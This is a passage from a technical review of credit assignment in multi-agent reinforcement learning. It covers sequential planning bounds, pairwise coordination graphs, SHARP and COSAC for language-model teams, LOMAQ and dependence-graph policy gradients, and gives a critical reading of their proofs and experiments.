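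The guarantee mentioned earlier rules out anything worse than half. For a one-step game in which an agent never adds more to a larger team, the argument is short. Let $g$ be the reward from planning in order and $o$ the best possible reward:

1. Add the optimal team to the planned team as extra agents. The enlarged team earns at least $o$, because extra agents never lower the reward.
2. The optimal version of agent $i$ adds no more to this larger team than it would add to the first $i-1$ planned agents.
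3. That is no more than the planned version of agent $i$ added, because its plan was the best available at that point.
4. The planned agents' gains sum to $g$, so the extra agents add at most $g$ in total. Therefore $o\le 2g$.

For tasks with several steps, Chen and colleagues estimate each gain from simulated trajectories of the earlier agents, which lowers the guaranteed total by a further $\varepsilon KH$ for $K$ agents and $H$ steps. With 15 agents, 100 local states, five actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a failure probability of 5 per cent, their formula requires about 78,000 trajectories per agent. The guaranteed total is then half the best total, minus 3, where the total can be at most 20. The planner must also estimate a gain for each of the 10,000 combinations of step, state and action, which takes about 780 million reward comparisons for each agent after the first.

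A second algorithm learns how the agents move instead of knowing it in advance. Measured against half the best total reward, its accumulated shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. It still needs to be able to query the reward of any subset of agents. Neither guarantee covers tasks like the crate, where a robot that plans first sees no gain from helping.

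### Credit for overlapping pairs

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assign credit to pairs of agents instead of individuals. Every pair is a region, so each agent belongs to several overlapping regions. A region's reward is the sum of its two members' difference rewards:

$$r^{\{i,k\}}=\big[U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})\big]+\big[U(N)-U(N\setminus\{k\})\big]$$

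Here $U$ measures how well the team covers a set of landmarks. They prefer adding the two agents' difference rewards to removing both agents at once because the sum distinguishes each agent's contribution. But if the pair shares landmark A in the earlier example, the pair's reward is $0+0=0$, although removing both agents would lower $U$ by 1. Each agent also belongs to $n-1$ pairs, so with ten agents the regional rewards together count each difference reward nine times.

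One shared network learns Q-functions for all the pairs. To choose a joint action, the agents exchange messages about how much each action is worth to the pairs they belong to. The computation grows with the number of pairs, which is 45 for ten agents, instead of the number of joint actions. Training requires every agent's position and a way to compute $U$ with any one agent removed, which takes 11 evaluations per step for ten agents.

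Overlap between regions causes a separate error. Each pair learns as if both members will later do what is best for that pair, but agent 1 may be unable to do what is best with agent 2 and what is best with agent 3 at the same time. The error bound of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues has a term for this error, which is zero if no agent belongs to more than one region. The bound has another term because messages can travel in loops and lead to a poor joint action. Their convergence theorems assume that a region's reward depends only on its two members, but the reward above depends on every agent's position.

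In tests with 3 to 10 agents, the method did better than five alternatives on landmark coverage and collision avoidance combined, although one alternative reached similar coverage with ten agents. The methods also differed in several other ways, such as how they handled collisions, so these results don't show how much the credit rule contributed.

### Removing one language model at a time

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies credit assignment to teams of language models. In its method, SHARP, a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers use tools such as web search to complete them. One model plays all the roles. The team reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

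Although the paper calls the credit Shapley-based, a worker's credit is a difference reward:

$$\text{credit}_m=R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $\tau$ is the complete record of the team's work and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is a version with worker $m$'s contribution masked. A true Shapley value would average over every subset of workers. In one example, a search worker found the percentage a question asked for. With that result hidden, the planner guessed from memory and was wrong, so the worker's credit was 1.

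If two workers find the same correct fact, masking either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get 0 credit. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of the workers' positive credits, so the planner also gets 0. SHARP reduces this problem by also giving every agent the team reward, weighted 0.9 like the individual credit, and adding a small reward for valid tool use.

After training, about 13 per cent of worker calls had positive credit and 4 per cent had negative credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* concludes that much of the remaining tool use could be redundant or neutral. Some of it may instead be overlap, where the team needed one of two workers but not both. Masking pairs of workers would distinguish this overlap from tool use the team didn't need at all.

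The credit can also be noisy because it compares individual answers. Even if a worker has no effect, the planner's answers may vary by chance. If the planner is right half the time, independently in the two versions, the worker's credit is 1 in a quarter of cases and −1 in another quarter.

On a 200-question test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy was 47.00 per cent without individual credit, 48.00 with credit for workers only and 50.76 with credit for workers and planner. The gain from crediting both amounts to only seven or eight questions. Averaged over four benchmarks, SHARP scored 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best method without individual credit.

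Masking the workers roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. SHARP needs no learned reward model, but it does need a reliable way to grade the new answers, so it suits questions with known answers better than tasks where each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute.

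## Training agents on learned local rewards

Agents that each maximise their own part of an additive reward can lower the team's total, as the spring-linked carts showed. Training therefore has to take teammates' later rewards into account, even when the reward is split perfectly.

### Why the team's total remains the objective

Suppose a robot can collect a parcel now for a reward of 1, but doing so blocks a corridor and reduces its teammate's reward by 3 at the next step. The team reward is additive, and the correct split gives the robot 1 and its teammate −3. With $\gamma=0.9$, collecting the parcel changes the team's return by $1-0.9\times3=-1.7$, but a robot that maximizes only its own reward still collects it.

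The agents should therefore maximise $\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$, where $Q_i$ is the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s local rewards. This also protects them from some errors in how the team reward is split. In the earlier delivery task, moving 4 per step between two agents' rewards made agent 1 abandon or delay the delivery. This change cancels in the sum, so a team that maximises the sum still delivers the parcel.

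Although only the total matters, splitting the reward helps by reducing noise. A learning method can then ignore rewards that an agent could not have affected, or learn several simple value functions instead of a single complicated one.

### Shared utilities in LOMAQ

LOMAQ, the algorithm of Zohar and colleagues, divides the team into groups that do not overlap. Each agent has a utility network $U_i(s_i,a_i)$ that scores its own actions, and each group $J$ has a value network $F_J$ that takes the utilities as inputs and predicts the group's expected return:

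$$F_J(U_1,\dots,U_n)\approx\sum_{i\in J}Q_i(s,a)$$

All groups share the same utilities, so $U_1$ has to help predict the returns of both agent 1 and its neighbours. The only constraint is that $F_J$ must never decrease when any utility rises.

If networks that satisfy this constraint can represent the true returns, greedy local choices maximise the total:

1. Each agent picks the action with its highest utility.
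2. No other joint action gives any $F_J$ a larger input, so none gives it a larger output. Every group's return is at its maximum.
3. The team's return is the sum of the groups' returns, so it is at its maximum too.

During training, each agent usually takes its highest-scoring action and sometimes a random one. The target for group $J$ is the sum of its members' local rewards plus $\gamma$ times the value that $F_J$ predicts for the next step, assuming every agent then takes its highest-scoring action. Training reduces the squared errors of all groups together and sets any negative weight in $F_J$ to zero to enforce the constraint. After training, the agents need only their utility networks.

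If the whole team forms one group, LOMAQ has the same structure as QMIX. Smaller groups give more specific feedback, but they make the constraint harder to satisfy, because a single joint action has to be best for every group at once. Zohar and colleagues give a one-step game in which this fails for groups of one:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Total | Learned total, separate groups | Learned total, one group |
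|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.21 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.20 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.20 | 2.99 |

When agent 2 plays 0, agent 1's switch to action 1 raises its own reward and lowers agent 2's. Predicting agent 1's reward therefore requires a higher utility for action 1, while predicting agent 2's requires a lower one. With separate groups, LOMAQ learned agent 1's rewards almost exactly, but for agent 2 it predicted about 1.25, the average of 2, 1, 1 and 1, whichever actions the agents took. The best joint action still ranked highest.

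Training agents on learned local rewards does not always improve the team reward. Suppose an action raises agent 1's reward by 2 and lowers each of three neighbours' rewards by 1, so the team loses 1. Over two records, one for each of agent 1's options, giving the action a high utility fits agent 1's reward and leaves a squared error of 0.5 for each neighbour, or 1.5 in total. Giving it a low utility fits the neighbours' rewards and leaves a squared error of 2 for agent 1. Training minimizes the error, so agent 1 learns the harmful action. This happens because squaring makes one large gain count for more than several small losses. Putting all four agents in one group would fix this but would make the feedback less specific.

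The robot in the corridor faces the same conflict, but its teammate's loss is larger than its own gain, so a fit with separate groups would tend to favour leaving the parcel. LOMAQ can therefore produce cooperation where the theorem's condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Whether the condition holds also depends on how the reward is split. If it holds with the whole team as one group, it also holds with separate groups under the uninformative split that gives every agent $r/n$, because all the agents then have the same objective. A more informative split can reveal conflicts of interest that the constraint cannot represent.

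Zohar and colleagues support the case for small groups with a regret bound for a one-step problem. Regret is the reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best action. For $n$ agents with $K$ actions each, the bound grows as $\sqrt{TK^n}$ for a standard algorithm and as $\sqrt{TnK}$ with groups of one. For 15 agents with two actions each, $K^n$ is 32,768 and $nK$ is 30. The learner observes each group's reward separately, so the bound does not cover rewards estimated from the team's total.

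### Fifteen agents in two environments

Zohar and colleagues tested LOMAQ with 15 agents, each in its own group, on the spring-linked carts and on the navigation task, where each agent has to cover landmarks within its own region. One version of LOMAQ received the true local rewards, and another learned them from the team reward during training. The comparison methods included several that learn from the team reward, as well as independent Q-learners trained on either their own rewards or the team's.

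Every 10,000 steps, they ran 20 test episodes without random exploration. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and plotted the average, lowest and highest returns.

Both versions of LOMAQ learned faster than the other methods and reached higher returns. The version with learned rewards reached the same policy as the version with true rewards, but slightly later, because it first had to learn how to split the team reward. Independent learners with their own local rewards fell short in both the navigation task and the cart task.

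The most useful comparison here is between the two versions of LOMAQ, because they differ only in the source of the rewards. It suggests that learning the split reduces performance only slightly when an exact split exists. Both environments guaranteed an exact split, though the navigation task did so only because agents observed how many others shared their landmark. The result therefore does not extend to rewards that need group terms. Sharing one reward network among identical agents also made the split easier to learn.

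The gap between LOMAQ and the selfish learners is harder to interpret because LOMAQ differs from independent Q-learning in more than its objective. It also has value networks that combine neighbours' utilities. In these experiments, each value network used utilities only from its own agent and that agent's direct neighbours, although a disturbance can travel along several carts. Wider neighbourhoods slightly slowed learning on the carts but slightly improved the final policy.

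There is no proof of convergence. An earlier method with separate value functions has a convergence guarantee, but Zohar and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the constraint after each update prevents that guarantee from carrying over.

### Waiting until an action can reach a teammate

Le and Ta use local rewards in a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions followed by high rewards. Since the objective is the total reward, agent $j$ should count every teammate's later rewards, but its action takes time to affect them. In a line of carts joined by springs, a push affects the next cart after one step and a cart seven places away after seven. Any reward the distant cart earns before then is noise to the agent that pushed.

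Let $T_{ji}$ be the number of steps before agent $j$'s action can affect agent $i$, with $T_{jj}=0$, and with $T_{ji}=\infty$ if it never can. From $m$ recorded episodes, the estimated gradient for agent $j$'s policy is

$$\frac1m\sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_j(a_{j,t}\mid s_{j,t})\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k\ge t+T_{ji}}\gamma^{k}\,r_{i,k}$$

The ordinary estimator starts the last sum at $k=t$ for every teammate. Leaving out the earlier rewards does not change the expected gradient, because $\nabla\log\pi_j$ averages zero over the agent's own choices, and so does its product with any reward that those choices cannot affect. (The main text of the paper has an extra factor of $\gamma^t$ in this formula, which would discount rewards twice. The variance calculation in its appendix leaves the factor out.)

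The dependence graph shows which agents can affect each other's next states. $T_{ji}$ is the length of the shortest path in this graph from agent $j$'s current action to agent $i$. The links can change as the agents move. Each agent learns only from its own reward if there are no links, and the method is almost the same as learning from the team reward if every agent affects every other.

Le and Ta bound the number of samples needed to reach a point where the gradient is at most of order $\varepsilon$. Let $\Gamma_j$ be the sum over all agents $i$ of the largest expected value of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$, let $\Gamma_{\max}$ be the largest $\Gamma_j$, and let $\Gamma$ be their sum, which is at most $n^2$. With local rewards of at most $R$, the bound is

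$$O\!\left(\frac{n\,\Gamma\,\Gamma_{\max}\,R^4\log(n/\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^4\log(1/\gamma)}\right)$$

For the ordinary estimator, $n^3$ replaces $n\,\Gamma$. The ratio of the two bounds is therefore $\Gamma/n^2$, which we can calculate for a team of 15:

| Team of 15 | $\Gamma$ | Bound relative to the ordinary estimator |
|---|---|---|
| No agent ever affects another | 15 | 7% |
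| Line of carts, $\gamma=0.9$ | 142 | 63% |
| Line of carts, $\gamma=0.99$ | 214 | 95% |
| Every agent affects every other at the next step, $\gamma=0.99$ | 223 | 99% |

The saving is large when many agents never meet and small when all agents are connected and look far ahead. Zohar and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ for their carts, so by this formula the graph would have saved only 5 per cent.

The exact powers of $n$ in the two bounds are doubtful. The proof assumes that the squared size of a sum of gradient terms is at most the sum of their squared sizes, which is false when the terms point in similar directions. Correcting this step changes both bounds, but the bound with the graph is still never larger than the one without it.

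### Learning which agents affect each other

The graph is often unknown. Le and Ta estimate it by training one network to predict agent $j$'s action from $j$'s own state, and another to predict the same action from $j$'s state together with agent $i$'s current and next states. If the extra information reduces the uncertainty about the action by more than 10 per cent, they add a link from $j$ to $i$. To allow for mistakes, their practical version keeps 5 per cent of the weight on rewards that, according to the estimated graph, the action could not have affected.

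This procedure detects the effects of actions but can miss the effects of states, as when a robot blocks a corridor by standing in it. The theory also assumes that an agent's local state determines which other agents can affect it next. This assumption fails whenever an agent has a limited field of view and another agent enters from outside it.

The first test of the method used a known graph and a landmark task in which one agent is responsible for the team's coverage and the others only for their own distance to a landmark. Random noise in every agent's reward made credit assignment harder. Learning from the team reward worked well in small teams but less well in larger ones, while the graph-based method performed well at every size.

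They then used learned graphs in a foraging game. Agents and food items have levels, and agents can collect an item only if their combined level is high enough. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) for two standard policy-gradient methods, MAPPO and IPPO, across six scenarios. MAPPO's value network takes the full state as input, while IPPO's takes only one agent's observations.

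| Rewards used | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Team total | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Local rewards with a learned graph | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The averages combine two different kinds of scenario. In the three standard scenarios, agents trained on their own rewards did better than agents trained on the team total. In the other three, collecting food took at least two agents, but only the highest-level agent received the reward. Agents trained on their own rewards failed to learn in two of these, because helping often earned them no reward. Le and Ta designed this rule to penalise selfish agents, so these results show that the method avoids the problem, but not how often the problem occurs.

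In six simulated battles, the learned graph did not improve performance overall. In most of them, it did about as well as MAPPO with the team reward, and QMIX was consistently strong.

The local rewards in these experiments came from the environment. The same estimator would work with learned rewards, provided that each depends only on its own agent's state and action. Le and Ta also allow a reward to depend directly on several agents and count it immediately for all of them, so the estimator could use group terms as well. However, the estimator cannot correct a bad fit. If an additive fit gives two agents too much reward for sharing a landmark, the gradient will lead them to share it.

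### Credit for what later agents do

When agents act one after another, each affects the team reward through its own fitted term and through the choices of those who follow. COSAC adds up both effects. If $\hat\varphi_j$ is agent $j$'s fitted term, agent $k$'s credit is

$$\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-E[\hat\varphi_k\mid a_{<k}]+\sum_{j>k}\Big(E[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{\le k}]-E[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_{<k}]\Big)$$

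where $a_{<k}$ are the actions before agent $k$'s and $a_{\le k}$ includes its own. The terms of earlier agents cancel because agent $k$ cannot change what they did. Any constants that the regression moved between agents cancel too.

The earlier ridge-regression example had fitted terms of $(-0.25,\,2.75)$ for agent 1 and $(0.25,\,2.25)$ for agent 2. Suppose agent 1 picks each action half the time and agent 2 copies it 90 per cent of the time. When both choose action 1, the team earns 5, which is 2.5 above its average:

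- Agent 1's own term is $2.75-1.25=1.5$ above average.
- Its choice also raises agent 2's expected term from 1.25 to 2.05, which adds 0.8 and brings its credit to 2.3.
- Agent 2's credit is only $2.25-2.05=0.2$, because after agent 1's choice it was already likely to choose action 1.

Without the second effect, agent 1 would get no credit for leading agent 2 to the better action.

To estimate the effect on later agents, COSAC samples their possible actions from their current policies and looks up the fitted terms. This takes computation but no new reward evaluations. COSAC updates the agents in the order in which they act, so when it updates agent $k$, the later agents still have the policies that produced the data. HA-GRPO, one of the methods in the comparison, instead reweights the data to account for already updated agents. The noise in those weights can grow exponentially with the number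 of updated agents.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared the methods in simulated one-step tasks with four actions per agent, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. They averaged over five strengths of interaction and three levels of dependence on earlier agents, with 300 seeds per setting. The table shows regret, scaled to be comparable across tasks:

| Agents | Same team reward for all | HA-GRPO | C3 | COSAC |
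|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.179 | 0.263 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.218 | 0.267 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.102 |

COSAC's lead over the plain team reward starts at four agents, where it is no larger than the standard error. It reaches 18 per cent at ten agents, which is less than the accuracy of COSAC's credits might suggest. In a separate test with 16 agents and additive rewards, the mean squared error of those credits was about a thirtieth of that from using the team reward. Agents can still learn from the plain team reward because, though noisy, it is correct on average.

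Accounting for an agent's effect on later agents clearly improved COSAC only in settings where agents initially copied the previous agent's action almost every time. When agents had no tendency to copy, COSAC did as well or slightly better without it.

### Teams of language models and simulated robots

Deshmukh and colleagues also trained four small language models to answer multiple-choice science questions from ARC, a set of school-level exam questions. Each model saw the reasoning and answers of those before it. One of the ten questions asked which material would spread out to fill a larger container. In one attempt the models answered air, water, water and air, and the team scored 0.5 because the two that answered air were right. A method that gives every model the same signal assigned each one −0.016. COSAC gave the two correct models positive credit, 0.040 and 0.138, and gave the other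 two −0.109 each.

The experiments used three team rewards. The first is the share of answers that are correct. The second is zero unless the most common answer is correct, in which case it equals the share of models that gave that answer. The third is an equal mixture of the first two.

| Team reward | Average during training, same signal | Average during training, COSAC | Final, same signal | Final, COSAC |
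|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the correct answer | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Even mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC's average was highest under every reward. Surprisingly, its lead was smallest for the share of correct answers, the only exactly additive reward of the three. These differences are uncertain because there were only ten questions. If we treat the runs as independent, COSAC's lead in the training average is about 1.6 standard errors for agreement, 2.6 for the mixture and 0.8 for the share of correct answers. Each run also trained repeatedly on a single question, so the results measure how quickly a team learns one answer, not whether it gets better at science questions.

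In the programming experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked in turn on short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The team reward was the fraction of unit tests that the final program passed. Over ten tasks with three seeds each, the average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 when every agent received the same signal. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this as a 61 per cent reduction in regret.

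The gain is weak evidence that COSAC helps in programming teams generally. One task, converting degrees to radians, produced 81 per cent of it. COSAC averaged 0.964 on that task and the other method 0.305. Without it, the reduction in regret is 24 per cent, and COSAC did better on three of the remaining nine tasks, worse on four and the same on two. The overall difference has a p-value of 0.051, but the test wrongly treats runs on the same task as independent. In 22 of the 30 paired runs, both methods finished with the same reward. COSAC also used four times the other method's learning rate, to compensate for its smaller credits, and neither method was tuned on these tasks.

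Results with simulated robots were similar. Five agents took turns placing pegs, where the reward was additive, or loading weights onto a beam, where the reward depended on the balance of all the weights. With exact placement, the average reward during training on the pegs was 0.944 for COSAC and 0.892 for the shared signal. On the beam, it was 0.963 for COSAC and 0.950 for the shared signal. When the placements were slightly random, COSAC still learned faster on the beam but finished with a reward of 0.977, below the shared signal's 0.980 and HA-GRPO's 0.989. Deshmukh and colleagues tuned the settings for COSAC and then used them for every method, which may have favoured COSAC.

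Much other work on language-model teams does not try to split the reward. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 papers and systems, selected up to May 2026, by where they assign rewards or credit. The largest group, with 23 entries, assigns them to individual agents, but nine of those entries use a reward shared by the team. Only two entries assign them to single messages, and only one of those, C3, estimates what would have happened with a different message. The selection is not a representative sample of the field.

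Zhang also describes commercial systems much larger than any team in these experiments. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports that its Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. In such systems a lead agent can decide during the task how many sub-agents to create and what each should do. COSAC's regression needs a fixed sequence of agents, each with its own set of terms, so applying it to these systems would first require a way to match sub-agents from one run to the next.
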